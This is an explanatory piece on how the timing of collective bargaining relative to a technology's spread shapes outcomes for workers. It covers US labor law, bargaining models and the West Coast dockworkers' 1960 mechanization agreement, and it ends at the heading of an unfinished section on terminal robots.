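# Collective Bargaining Before and After a New Technology Spreads: Cases from Dockworkers to Screenwriters

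## What it means to bargain before or after a technology spreads

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union over pay, hours and working conditions. A successful negotiation produces a contract, also called a collective agreement, that binds both sides for a fixed number of years. New technology disrupts these agreements because it can eliminate the work that a contract sets pay for. Some workers had a contract covering a new machine before employers had bought many of them, some won terms while the machine was spreading, and others organized only once it was doing most of the work. How much this timing matters bears on what workers can expect from bargaining over artificial intelligence (AI), since most have yet to sign a contract that mentions it.

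### Unions, contracts and strikes

A US union usually gains the right to bargain for workers by winning a vote. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which governs most private employers, workers in a defined group, such as the maintenance staff of one plant, can choose a union by majority. That union then bargains for everyone in the group, including those who voted against it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs the elections and rules on complaints that an employer or union has broken the law. Other statutes cover public employees and railway and airline workers, and the act does not cover independent contractors.

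Most American workers have no union. In 2025, unions represented 11.2 percent of wage and salary workers, about 16.5 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Union members made up 10.0 percent of these workers, half the 1983 rate, and 5.9 percent of those in the private sector.

A US union contract usually runs three to six years. The contract in *Newspaper Printing Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, between a company and the typographers' union in Nashville, covered 1972 to 1975. A machine that comes on the market in a contract's first year may therefore have been in use for some time before the parties next negotiate.

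A strike is a collective refusal to work, and it gives a union much of its bargaining power, but the law and many contracts limit its use. According to the NLRB's *The Right to Strike*, workers who strike for better terms remain employees, but their employer may fill their jobs while they are out. Workers who strike against an employer's illegal conduct can get their jobs back even if the employer must dismiss the replacements. Many contracts also contain a no-strike clause, and an employer can usually fire workers who break one. In practice, a union can seldom threaten a strike until its contract is about to run out, and even then it must give written notice.

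### What a US employer has to bargain over

As a rule of thumb, a US employer may decide on its own to introduce a new technology, unless its contract says otherwise, but must bargain over the effects on jobs and pay. The rule comes from the National Labor Relations Act, which requires both sides to bargain in good faith about "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. An employer must bargain before changing one, and if talks fail both sides can turn to economic pressure. The duty is only to negotiate, so an employer that has heard the union out and supplied the information it needs can still refuse its proposals and risk a strike. Any other lawful topic is permissive, which means the parties may discuss it and write an enforceable clause about it, but neither side may hold up an agreement by insisting on it. A union's say over a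 new machine therefore depends heavily on whether the purchase is a mandatory or a permissive subject.

Two U.S. Supreme Court rulings help define which decisions an employer must bargain over, though neither involved new machinery. *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964) concerned a manufacturer in Emeryville, California. Four days before its maintenance workers' contract expired, the company told their union that it had decided to give the work to an outside firm and that negotiating a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely from lower benefit costs, tighter schedules and work quotas. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the decision itself, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. It reasoned in part that the company was only replacing one group of workers with another to do the same job in the same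 plant: "No capital investment was contemplated."

In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that investing in labor-saving machinery was among the decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and that nothing in the ruling obliged an employer to bargain over it. Only three of the eight justices who took part signed the opinion, so it did not settle the law.

Seventeen years later a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court quoted Stewart with approval in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning contractor had stopped working for a Brooklyn nursing home after a dispute over its weekly fee and dismissed about 35 workers, who had voted for a union four months earlier. The Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over its decision to stop. When a business decision puts jobs at stake, it ruled, the employer must bargain only if the benefit to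 labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The majority reasoned that management may need speed and secrecy, and that a union could use a right to bargain just to cause delay. The company did have to bargain over the effects of the closing, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", and it eventually agreed on severance pay with the union. In a footnote the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation.

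Lower tribunals had already considered automation and had taken a view more favorable to unions than Stewart's. In 1962 the NLRB ruled against a group of newspapers that had changed their typesetting process without bargaining, and called the effect of automation on employment a "joint responsibility" of employers and unions. The Eighth Circuit relied on that phrase in *National Labor Relations Board v. Columbia Tribune Publishing Company* (1974), a case about a Missouri daily that had made the same change. Skilled printers there had cast lines of type in molten metal, and the new process needed people only to paste up printed text for a camera. The publisher told seven senior printers to expect the composing room to shrink by about half, stalled when the union asked for practice on the new equipment, and meanwhile hired and trained newcomers to run it. The court upheld the Board's finding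 that the paper had not bargained in good faith. *The Future of Work is Now* (Rosenfeld, 2018) recounts that four years later the same court required a television station to bargain over the introduction of portable video cameras, not just its effects. Both Eighth Circuit rulings came before *First National Maintenance*, so it is uncertain how much force they still have.

Lawyers read this record differently, partly according to whom they represent. Rosenfeld, who acts for unions, argues that most technological changes at work are mandatory subjects of bargaining, and that the fear of delay carries little weight for AI because employers usually plan such changes long in advance and could start talks sooner. The National Law Review's *Future Script* (2025), which advises entertainment companies, treats the decision to introduce AI as a generally permissive subject that can become mandatory,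 for example when the employer uses AI to cut the workforce. But in Jackson Lewis' *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now advises employers, tells them that if AI affects working conditions, they cannot put it into use until they have bargained in good faith.

When a dispute separates the decision from its effects, unions tend to fight over the effects. A Pittsburgh newspaper that was going all-digital dropped two days of its print edition and laid off two employees. In the resulting case, decided by the NLRB (2022), the agency's prosecutor did not argue that the paper had to bargain over going digital, and the dispute was over the layoffs. The rule of thumb is therefore a fair guide to how the parties behave, but no Supreme Court holding on automation supports it.

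A contract can limit or expand an employer's freedom to act without bargaining. It can require the employer to consult the union about new equipment, or it can include a "management rights" clause in which the union gives up some of its right to bargain over changes. The NLRB has switched between standards for how explicit that waiver must be. In December 2024, in a case about cameras on garbage trucks, the Board returned to an older standard. Under that standard, as OnLabor (2024) summarized it, an employer may act alone only on issues where the union specifically waived bargaining. Kaplan, who prefers a looser standard, told employers in August 2026 that this one still applied and that they should not count on a general clause to cover AI. Most contracts Kaplan had seen contained no language on AI.

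### Three dates

Comparing dockworkers with screenwriters requires dating events in both cases the same way. Suppose a parcel company's sorters win a union in 2010. That year is their representation date, when they first have a recognized union able to bargain for them. Their clause date is 2016, when they sign the first contract that sets any terms for sorting robots. The spread date is 2022, when robots handle half of all parcels.

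"Early", "during" and "late" describe how far the technology had spread by the clause date. If robots were sorting less than about a tenth of the parcels in 2016, the sorters bargained early. If they had first won a robot clause in 2019, when robots handled a quarter of the parcels, they would have bargained during the spread, and a first clause in 2023 would have been late. The cutoffs are conventions, so a clause at 9 percent is hardly different from one at 11 percent. In some industries nobody counted, so the label is a judgment based on what people wrote at the time.

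Whether a group of workers is early or late to bargain depends on the technology. Suppose the company had put barcode scanners on every belt by 2005, five years before the sorters had a union. The sorters would be late to bargain over scanners but early to bargain over robots. Already having a union may help them when the robots arrive, even if they never recovered what they lost to the scanners.

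The date a union gains the right to represent workers matters legally because the employer has no union to bargain with before then. In the NLRB's *Winchell Co* (1994), that date fell in the middle of a run of layoffs. Employees of a Philadelphia printer sought a union election in June 1989 and voted in May 1990, but the company contested the result and the union was not certified until July 1991. By then the company had laid off 44 workers from the group the union would represent. An employer that makes changes while a result is pending takes a legal risk, but nobody had brought a charge over these layoffs. The company laid off 23 more workers in the following year, and the Board held that it should have bargained over those layoffs. The company had argued that its investment in desktop computers changed the direction of its business, as the decision to close did in *First National Maintenance*.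 The Board replied that the computers had changed the operation by "degree not kind", and noted that they accounted for only 2 percent of sales. Negotiations began in October 1992, more than three years after the workers first asked for a vote.

The cleaners in Brooklyn had a similar problem. Their union was certified only after the contractor's trouble with the nursing home had begun, and the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the company therefore had not broken off any existing negotiations or agreement.

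Winning a union does not guarantee a contract clause on a new technology, because the law requires bargaining but leaves the terms to the parties. According to JD Supra's *NLRB Declines to Expand Remedies in Refusal-to-Bargain Cases*, the Board refused in 2026 to make employers that unsuccessfully contest a union's certification pay workers what a first contract might have given them. An employer can lose such a challenge and owe little for the delay. If a technology is spreading quickly, workers who unionize early can still get a clause late. Whether a late clause is also weak depends on how the technology changes each side's bargaining power.

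### The terms, and how to judge them

Three outcomes matter in every case: who keeps the work, who gets the gains from doing it more cheaply, and who controls how fast the technology is introduced. The same few kinds of contract terms recur, and each mainly affects one or two of these outcomes.

| Term | What it gives workers | Outcome it mainly affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jurisdiction | A right for union members to do a given kind of work | Who keeps the work |
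| Job guarantee | A promise not to dismiss existing workers, or to pay them, when machines reduce the work | Who keeps the work, for people already employed |
| Share of the savings | Higher pay, money for a fund, or a fee when the employer uses the technology | Who gets the gains |
| Advance notice | Warning before a change, and time to respond | Pace, slightly |
| Consent | A right for the worker or union to agree to or refuse a particular use | Pace, and often the gains |
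| Veto | A power to keep the technology out while the contract lasts | Pace |

A job guarantee usually lets the employer shrink the staff by attrition, or not replacing people who leave. The guarantee can therefore protect every current worker while the occupation disappears.

A union's jurisdiction, its exclusive right to certain work, can decide whether the other contract terms are worth having. The Nashville contract gave the typographers "all composing room work", a phrase broad enough to cover new methods. The Missouri publisher first offered to keep the union's jurisdiction over the old metal process, which the paper was abandoning for nearly everything except classified advertisements. He then offered to keep the whole old clause but add that anyone could do the work. The union rejected both offers. Its negotiators said that without the exclusive right to the work, the wage scale "wouldn't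 mean a thing". The Eighth Circuit called both concessions meaningless.

Weaker terms are easier for unions to get. The U.S. Supreme Court found in 1981 that clauses on notice and effects were more common in American contracts than clauses giving unions a part in decisions about the scope of the business. The National Law Review suggests that companies offer training, a joint committee and notice of AI pilots. It also suggests severance terms for layoffs caused by technology, worded to cancel any further duty to bargain over the effects. Whether such a clause is a bad bargain for the workers depends on the size of the severance and on how many of them end up needing it.

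Employers have their own reasons to settle early. Kaplan advises them to bring the union in while they are still choosing and testing an AI system, because an employer that tries to blindside its workers will get stuck in negotiations before it can use the system.

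## Why timing could change bargaining power

### What each side has without a deal

Economists usually model a wage negotiation by asking what each side would have if the talks failed. They call this the disagreement payoff. In the standard model, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus a share of whatever agreement adds, and the size of the share reflects its bargaining strength. Workers get

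$$W = d_w + \beta\,(R - d_w - d_f)$$

where $R$ is what the firm takes in when everyone is working, $d_w$ and $d_f$ are the disagreement payoffs of the workers and the firm, and $\beta$ is the workers' share of the gain, between 0 and 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed the underlying solution in 1950. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, tied it to how people haggle. They modeled two sides trading offers, each with a reason to settle because it is impatient or because talks might break down, and showed that the outcome approaches Nash's as that pressure becomes very small.

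Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million a year, its workers could earn $40 million elsewhere, and the two sides have equal bargaining strength. If a strike stops all output, the firm earns nothing without a deal. A deal then adds $60 million to what the two sides could earn separately, so the workers get 40 + 60/2 = $70 million. If the firm installs a machine that would let it earn $40 million during a strike, a deal adds only $20 million, and the workers get 40 + 20/2 = $50 million. Because the two sides split the gain equally, the workers lose fifty cents for every dollar the firm can earn without them, or $20 million a year in this case, even though the firm has dismissed nobody and its normal output is the same.

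The example assumes workers can fall back on the $40 million at any moment, but strikers often can't. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, argues that workers' fallback depends partly on their income during the strike, such as strike pay, and partly on what they could earn elsewhere. Barth gives outside earnings more weight the sooner workers would have to give up the strike. In Barth's model, a poor enough outside job has no effect. If the workers in the example had no strike pay, they would get $50 million before the machine came, half of the total. With the machine, bargaining alone would leave them $30 million, so the firm would have to pay the $40 million they could earn by leaving. The machine would still cost them money, but $10 million instead of $20 million.

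Some evidence suggests that a machine can lower wages before anyone uses it. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) compared US wages with an index of how easily employers could automate each job, and found that the threat alone reduced pay, more so where unions were denser. One reason, under the formula, is that workers with no bargaining strength earn $40 million with or without the machine, so the threat cannot lower their pay. Leduc and Liu (2024) built the same threat into a model of the business cycle, and argue that it helps explain why wages change so little when unemployment rises and falls.

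German evidence on unions suggests the opposite. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimates that the average manufacturing worker there receives 79 cents of the last euro he or she brings in. Exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in areas of East Germany where unions were weaker. The two studies' results may differ because Arnoud looks at wages and Byambasuren at the gap between wages and what workers produce. Unions may also give workers more to lose and, if they are strong enough, the means to keep it.

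### What a contract signed beforehand is worth

Suppose the union had signed a five-year contract at $70 million a year, and the machine arrived at the end of the first year. For the remaining four years the workers would get $70 million instead of $50 million, a total gain of $80 million. If the machine had arrived a year before the contract expired, the gain would have been $20 million. In the simple model, the next contract then settles at $50 million. An early contract can therefore delay the loss only until it expires, unless its terms change something that lasts longer than the contract.

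In the US, the old terms last a little longer than the contract, because an employer covered by the National Labor Relations Act may not change them on its own until talks reach an impasse. *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (Cramton and Tracy, 1992) examined 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, all involving at least 1,000 workers. In 47 percent of them the workers carried on under the expired contract, which the paper calls a holdout, and only 10 percent involved a strike. The median holdout lasted 32 days, which would be worth less than $2 million to the workers in the example. A holdout also gives the union a better fallback, because members collect the old wage while they negotiate. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a union with a high expired wage holds out, and one whose wage has fallen behind strikes. But the model leaves out lockouts, which an employer may think worthwhile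 if the saving is large enough.

The $80 million also depends on the contract fixing the workers' total pay. Dowrick and Spencer (1994) point out in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation* that most contracts fix a wage and leave the number of jobs to the employer. A firm bound only to a wage can employ fewer people at that wage. A union that wants the full value of signing early therefore needs terms that cover the machine itself, such as a job guarantee or a share of the savings.

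Jurisdiction over the machine can be worth more than either, because it changes the disagreement payoff. If only union members know how to run the machine, it stops when they strike. The firm's earnings during a strike then fall back to zero and the workers' pay returns to $70 million, even when the negotiation comes after the first contract expires. This advantage lasts only until the firm can easily train or hire other operators.

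### Reasons to wait

A union that bargains early has to guess what the technology will be worth. Suppose the machine raises the firm's revenue to $160 million and lets it earn $40 million during a strike. A union that bargained afterwards would get 40 + 80/2 = $80 million, so one that had locked in $70 million would get $10 million a year less. In general, workers gain from a machine that adds more to what the firm earns with them than to what it earns without them.

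Lock-in is worse when the contract sets a formula, because the parties tend to start from the old formula when they renegotiate. A fixed annual payment gives workers no share of the extra gains if the technology does better than expected. A percentage adjusts automatically, but the parties still have to agree on the base it applies to, and Hollywood's writers and actors came to regret the base they accepted for home video. A union can limit the damage by signing for a short term or reserving the right to reopen the clause, though a short contract also gives up part of the protection that made signing early worthwhile.

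A union's power can also discourage the investment. Suppose a different machine is useless without the workers, adds $50 million a year to revenue, and costs the firm $30 million a year whether or not it runs. The machine is worth buying because it leaves $20 million to divide. But once the firm has committed to the cost, the union can bargain over the whole $50 million, and the firm's half, $25 million, doesn't cover the $30 million it owes.

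| Same firm, equal bargaining strength | Workers get | Firm keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | $70m | $30m |
| Firm buys the machine, then bargains | $95m | $25m |
| Both sign a binding contract, then firm buys | $80m | $40m |

A firm that foresees the $25 million will not buy, and both sides get the outcome in the top row. Economists call this problem hold-up. The classic treatment, Grout's *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (1984), shows that without binding contracts a firm behaves as if its equipment cost more than the purchase price, and that this hidden cost rises with the union's power. Past some level of power, the union itself ends up worse off. In the example that level is a 40 percent share, at which the firm would still buy the machine and the union would get $84 million. The equally matched union, which is stronger, gets $70 million.

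The bottom row of the table supports bargaining early, although hold-up is often cited as a reason for unions to hold back. A contract helps if it is signed before the purchase and both sides will honor it. But a crane or a printing press lasts much longer than a US contract, so the firm has to expect another negotiation while it is still paying for the machine. It can avoid that negotiation by putting the machine in a non-union plant. The members' early contract then protects their terms at a site that is losing work.

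It is less clear how much unions deter investment in practice. Manufacturing data from a set of OECD countries between 1980 and 2000 fit Grout's account. Union coverage reduced investment per worker more in sectors where more of the capital was sunk, meaning that firms could not get the money back by selling it. Theorists have also found effects in the opposite direction. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* describes firms that invest heavily before bargaining to show workers that they are productive employers, and this can outweigh the hold-up effect. Dowrick and Spencer cite other work in which high union wages give firms a reason to buy labor-saving equipment.

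The middle row is also the best case for waiting. A union that kept quiet until the firm had bought the machine would get $95 million, $15 million more than by signing first. An employer with an idle machine and loans to repay is easier to pressure than one that can still call off the purchase. This tactic works only if the firm does not see it coming and the machine cannot run without the workers. When the machine could run through a strike, waiting lost the workers $20 million a year.

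### When unions oppose labor-saving technology

So far the number of jobs has stayed the same. Dowrick and Spencer ask when a union would be right to oppose a machine that lets fewer people do the same work, and their answer starts with how much more the firm would sell. Suppose a machine makes each of 1,000 workers 10 percent more productive. Costs fall, so the firm can cut its price. If sales grow by 21 percent, it needs 1,100 workers. If they grow by only 5 percent, it needs about 955. Equivalently, a small improvement of this kind reduces employment if a 1 percent pay rise would reduce jobs by less than 1 percent, in which case economists call labor demand inelastic. Workers who can raise their pay without losing many jobs are therefore the most likely to lose jobs when a machine makes them more productive.

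A union may accept a new technology that eliminates jobs, because it may win higher pay for the workers who remain. In Dowrick and Spencer's linear model, a union always welcomes the innovation if it wants only to maximize its members' total gain over what they could earn elsewhere. A union opposes the innovation only if it gives jobs more weight than that, and Dowrick and Spencer cite a survey of the research that finds most unions do. They find no systematic link between a union's strength and its hostility to technology. In a 1984 survey of 775 British plants, 6 percent of union representatives were strongly resistant to technical change, 27 percent were slightly resistant, and the rest were in favor.

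Dowrick and Spencer assume that bargaining over pay follows the decision to innovate, because a firm and its union often cannot make believable promises about wages in advance. An early contract that does make such promises could persuade a union to accept a technology it would otherwise oppose, and so could a job guarantee. They expect unemployment insurance, or a union scheme for sharing income among members, to reduce opposition for the same reason. However, they study small improvements in workers' productivity and leave out changes in the disagreement payoff, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover a machine that can replace the whole staff in a strike. A union might reasonably resist such a machine even if employment were set to grow.

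Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2006), in *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, find that foreign competition often makes unions less cooperative about new technology, even though a firm that falls behind will lose sales. They model two firms in two countries that sell in both markets, with a union setting the wage at one of them. When trade costs fall, that firm usually gains more sales abroad than it loses at home and needs more workers. A given pay rise then eliminates a smaller proportion of the jobs, so labor demand is less elastic and a labor-saving machine is more likely to reduce employment. The result requires trade in both directions and a home market that is not too large, which means less than twice the size of the foreign one if the firms make identical products.

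Lommerud and colleagues assume that the union decides whether to accept the technology. They made this assumption to learn what workers would want, not because unions usually have the choice. A new company, for example, can build an automated plant before it hires anyone. They also note that the model fits the original Luddites poorly, because these English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, when demand for their labor was very low.

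### Why one employer's contract may not slow an industry

A union may want to slow automation as well as win compensation for it. The AI Layoff Trap, an economic model from 2026, suggests that bargaining with a single employer can achieve only part of that slowdown. In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, including the industry's own workers. A firm that automates a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then spends less, which reduces sales at every firm. With seven firms, the one that automated bears a seventh of the loss.

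In one example from the model, a task costs $1 by hand and 30 cents by AI, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages. Each automated task therefore saves the firm 70 cents but cuts the industry's sales by 35 cents, of which the firm itself loses 5. With integration costs that rise as a firm automates more, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks. The owners' combined profit would be highest at 35 percent, even without counting harm to workers. Each firm would automate 65 percent whatever its rivals did, so firms would automate too much even if they understood the problem.

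If each firm bargains with its own workers over severance, a payment of 20 cents for each automated task makes automation less profitable and gives displaced workers something to spend, which shrinks the 30-point gap to about 21 points. To close the gap, severance would have to replace all the income that displaced workers lose, which here is 70 cents, the firm's entire saving. Bargaining falls short because most of the remaining damage falls on rival firms, whose workers still have their jobs and wages and have no standing to negotiate with the firm that automated. A tax of 30 cents on each automated task would close the gap, because it would charge each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

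The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they move into better-paid jobs, firms in the model automate too little instead of too much. The result also requires competition among firms, since a single firm would bear the whole loss of sales, and it assumes that workers spend a good part of their pay in the industry that employs them. Whether AI has displaced enough people to matter is still in dispute. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that hiring of entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI fell markedly around 2022, but that the decline was not notable until 2024 once researchers controlled for other causes.

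Unions might also be able to change one of the conditions that make agreements among firms fail in the model. An agreement to hold back on automation closes the gap only if every firm joins, and each firm has a reason to cheat because its rivals cannot see how much it automates. A collective agreement is enforceable, and union members inside each firm can see what it is doing. An industry-wide contract might therefore work where a voluntary pact would fail, although the model does not include that case and the contract would not cover firms abroad.

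### What the cases can test

These arguments lead to different expectations about workers who bargained early, during the spread or late:

- If the firm's ability to run without its workers matters most, early clauses should beat late ones, and by the widest margin where the machine needs few people. The advantage should fade at expiration unless the union kept the work of running the machine.
- If sunk investment matters most, the best terms should go to unions that bargained after employers had paid for equipment that still needed a crew.
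- If nobody could tell what the technology would be worth, early formulas should look worse at each renewal, and unions that waited until the money was visible should have better ones.
- If hold-up matters most, strong early terms should be followed by delayed investment or by work moving to non-union sites. Members at the time would do well and there would be fewer of them later.
- If competition among employers sets the pace, a clause with one employer should change what its workers receive but hardly affect how fast the industry automates.

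Timing might also explain very little. A union strong enough to win an early clause might have done well whenever it bargained, and whether unions organize by firm, craft or industry affects what they ask for. The most useful comparisons are therefore between workers who faced the same technology at different stages of its spread, as dockworkers on the two US coasts and in Britain did with the shipping container.

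## West Coast dockworkers and the 1960 mechanization agreement

### Dock work before the container

In the early 1950s most ocean cargo traveled as break bulk, meaning separate barrels, bales, crates and sacks. Longshoremen built the pieces into sling loads on the pier, winches swung the loads aboard, and a gang in the hold stowed everything by hand. According to *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (Levinson, 2012), longshoremen also tracked cargo, repaired equipment and planned how to load each ship to keep it stable at sea.

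West Coast longshoremen had a union long before anything threatened to replace their work. They won recognition after a strike in 1934 and three years later formed the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU). Its president, Harry Bridges, was an Australian-born Marxist whom the US government tried three times to deport. The union's hiring halls sent out whoever had worked least, and longshoremen used hundreds of short strikes to win rules about how much labor each job needed. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men worked a hold where two or four would often do, and Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how half of them drank coffee or played cards while the others worked. Longshoremen could also insist on unpacking cargo that arrived on a pallet and stacking it again.

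Malcom McLean, a trucking company owner, launched US container shipping in April 1956, when a converted tanker carried 58 of his truck-sized boxes from Newark to Houston. A factory could pack a box, and nobody had to handle the contents again until they reached the customer. According to the website Waterfront Action, the longshore work on one ship took 11,088 hours before containers and about 850 after.

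### How the union came to sell its rules

ILWU leaders had resisted machines for two decades, but in 1957 they informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen held in their work rules. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) gives two reasons. Costly cargo handling was sending coastal freight to trucks and railroads, and the leaders feared that the government would impose worse terms if they kept resisting. The union also had few allies. The CIO, one of the country's two big labor federations, had expelled it over alleged Communist control, and Bridges failed in 1959 to persuade the East Coast union to bargain jointly.

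The employers first contributed money under the 1959 contract, putting $1.5 million into a fund for fully registered men to induce them to accept labor-saving devices. Over the following year, the employers tested whether the union would live up to its existing commitments. Five months of further talks produced the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 18, 1960.

By the dating used here, the ILWU bargained early over containers. Containers carried 494,000 tons in 1960, between 2 and 3 percent of the coast's cargo by Keesling's count. In 1970 they carried 8.7 million tons, a little over a fifth, so the spread date came after that. The container figures come from a book by Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director during the talks, as summarized in Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023). The union bargained at a later stage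 in the spread of other machines. Pallets and forklifts were already in use by 1960, and sugar had begun to move in bulk on conveyor belts in 1942.

### The agreement of October 18, 1960

The employers' body, the Pacific Maritime Association, won the right to change work methods, use labor-saving devices and direct the work through its own representatives. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) barred rules requiring "the hiring of unnecessary men" and explicitly banned the four-on, four-off system. The minimum gang in the hold fell from the customary eight men to four, plus two for unloading by hand and four for loading by hand. The old limit on sling loads still applied only where the crew, conditions and method had not changed since the parties set it. Cargo that arrived on pallets could go aboard as it was.

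The agreement also changed how disputes were handled. If the two sides disagreed about the crew size for a new method, the employer's number applied while the grievance went forward, and the men could stop work only over genuine health and safety issues. The union pledged that safety would "not be used as a gimmick". If longshoremen stopped work in violation of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund.

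In return the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, which with the $1.5 million already set aside made $29 million. Part of it paid for retirement and other benefits, including, by Carlsson's account, a $7,920 bonus for men over 62 who retired early. The rest stood behind a job guarantee, a weekly minimum of 35 hours' pay. The guarantee had several limits:

- It covered only "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", so it shrank as they left and new recruits had no claim.
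- It applied only when hours fell because of the new methods, and not when a weak economy reduced cargo.
- If the $5 million a year did not cover everything, all guarantees and benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers' cost was fixed, and the workers carried the risk that machines would eliminate more work than expected.

Longshoremen also kept jurisdiction over sorting, stacking and building loads on the dock. But the agreement's main text did not mention containers or give the union any claim to work done away from the dock, so a container packed at a warehouse ten miles inland could go straight onto a ship. Levinson thinks nobody could have foreseen in 1960 how much work would move inland or to computers.

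Over a third of the members who voted opposed the deal, and younger men were especially critical. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, argued that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions it had inherited.

### What the employers saved

Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, roughly seven times what it paid into the fund, but gives no method. Keesling calculated the savings for each year by working out how many hours that year's cargo would have taken at 1960 productivity, subtracting the hours longshoremen actually worked, and multiplying the difference by that year's hourly labor cost. In 1965, for example, longshoremen moved 26.7 million tons in 24.4 million hours. At the 1960 rate of 0.837 tons an hour, they would have needed 31.9 million hours. The 7.5 million hours saved, at $5.31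 each, come to $40 million.

Keesling totaled the savings only for 1960 to 1977 as a whole, at nearly $4.1 billion. His method gives about $130 million for the years of the first agreement, so the fund returned a little under a quarter of the labor savings to the workers. Carlsson's $200 million may be right if it includes the value of getting ships out of port sooner, which Keesling left out. However, Keesling credits the deal with every productivity gain after 1960, including any that would have happened without it.

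Keesling's yearly figures also show when the employers' gains arrived:

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

During the first agreement, hourly labor costs rose about as fast as productivity, so employers' labor cost per ton was about the same in 1966 as in 1960. Cargo grew so quickly, partly because of the Vietnam War, that total hours rose. The fund therefore had $13 million left when the contract ended, and the union distributed most of it as $1,200 bonuses.

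The 1966 contract included the largest wage increase in longshore history and a $13,000 retirement payment, but dropped the job guarantee. Hours then fell by a quarter in four years. Employers put $34.5 million into the new five-year fund, while Keesling's method gives savings of almost $600 million from mid-1966 through 1970. The union had kept the guarantee while few members needed it and gave it up just before many did. This fits the warning that an early bargainer has to guess what a technology will be worth. However, containers were already arriving in 1966, and the union could have corrected its guess then instead of choosing cash and pensions.

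### The demand for more machines

Employers at first gained more from dropping the old rules than from buying equipment. Heavier sling loads and smaller gangs cost them nothing, but longshoremen scrawled complaints about "Bridges loads" on the piers. In 1963 Bridges told the employers that the union would "push to make the addition of machines compulsory". The shipping lines were reluctant to spend the money, so the union filed grievances about the lack of machinery. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to provide more forklifts and winches, according to a passage from Levinson's *The Box* reprinted in Air Freight News.

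The union had a guaranteed share of the gains but no right to its old crew sizes, so it had good reason to want machines sooner. Without them, its members would have to lift more by hand. But the episode suggests that a deal to permit machines does not by itself get employers to buy them.

### The men outside the guarantee, and the strike of 1971

The 1960 guarantee did not cover men with limited registration, known as B-men. They got work only after the fully registered men and had no vote in the union. Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* argues that they also took most of the unpleasant jobs and had to work harder. A second division opened among the fully registered men in 1966, when employers began hiring skilled crane and machine operators full time instead of through the hiring hall. These "steady men" worked long hours for high pay, while many of the men in the hall got three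 days a week.

The union did not win terms for packing containers until 1969, when employers agreed that longshoremen would do this work at or near the docks. The terms excluded the great majority of containers, which were packed at factories. The Teamsters union already represented most workers at the inland freight stations.

On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 longshoremen began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), their opening demands included a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in gang size, more container work and the end of the mechanization fund. Wages and the steady men were also in dispute, so the strike was not only a response to the 1960 deal. But the demands over work and pay guarantees sought protections that the deal had left out or the union had since given up.

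The union was poorly placed to sustain a strike. According to Boyden, it had no strike fund, so members lived on military cargo work, which kept the largest companies' ships sailing at a profit. Longshoremen in British Columbia, who had a separate contract, unloaded diverted American cargo. President Nixon obtained an injunction that sent the strikers back to work from October until late December, and Bridges then extended the truce. Boyden counts 230 ships exposed to a strike on December 23 and only 47 when it resumed on January 17. In the bargaining model's terms, the employers had used the interval to improve their disagreement payoff.

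The strike ended in February 1972 after 134 days. Longshoremen got a raise of 72 cents an hour and a weekly guarantee of 36 hours' pay for fully registered men and 18 hours' pay for B-men. Employers would pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers packed within 50 miles of a port by workers other than longshoremen. The employers' liability for the guarantee was capped at $5.2 million a year, although the union had earlier refused any cap. Federal wage controllers cut the raise to 42 cents, and in May a federal judge struck down the container tax. In June another ruling went against the older rules on container packing.

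Carlsson and Boyden both treat the strike as a defeat, and it largely was on container work and steady men, but the union recovered ground on income security. The 1973 contract, signed without a strike, barred any cut in the registered workforce except by attrition. Fairley, who had helped negotiate the original deal and so had a stake in its reputation, concluded in 1979 that the setback had been temporary and that "no one has been laid off". Registered membership fell only from 16,002 in 1960 to 14,381 in 1970. Average yearly earnings of fully registered men rose from $8,626 in 1970 to $16,410 in 1977, well ahead of prices. The jobs lost were ones that never opened, because by 1977 the ports needed half the hours they had needed in 1960 to move almost three times the cargo.

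### Robots on the terminals

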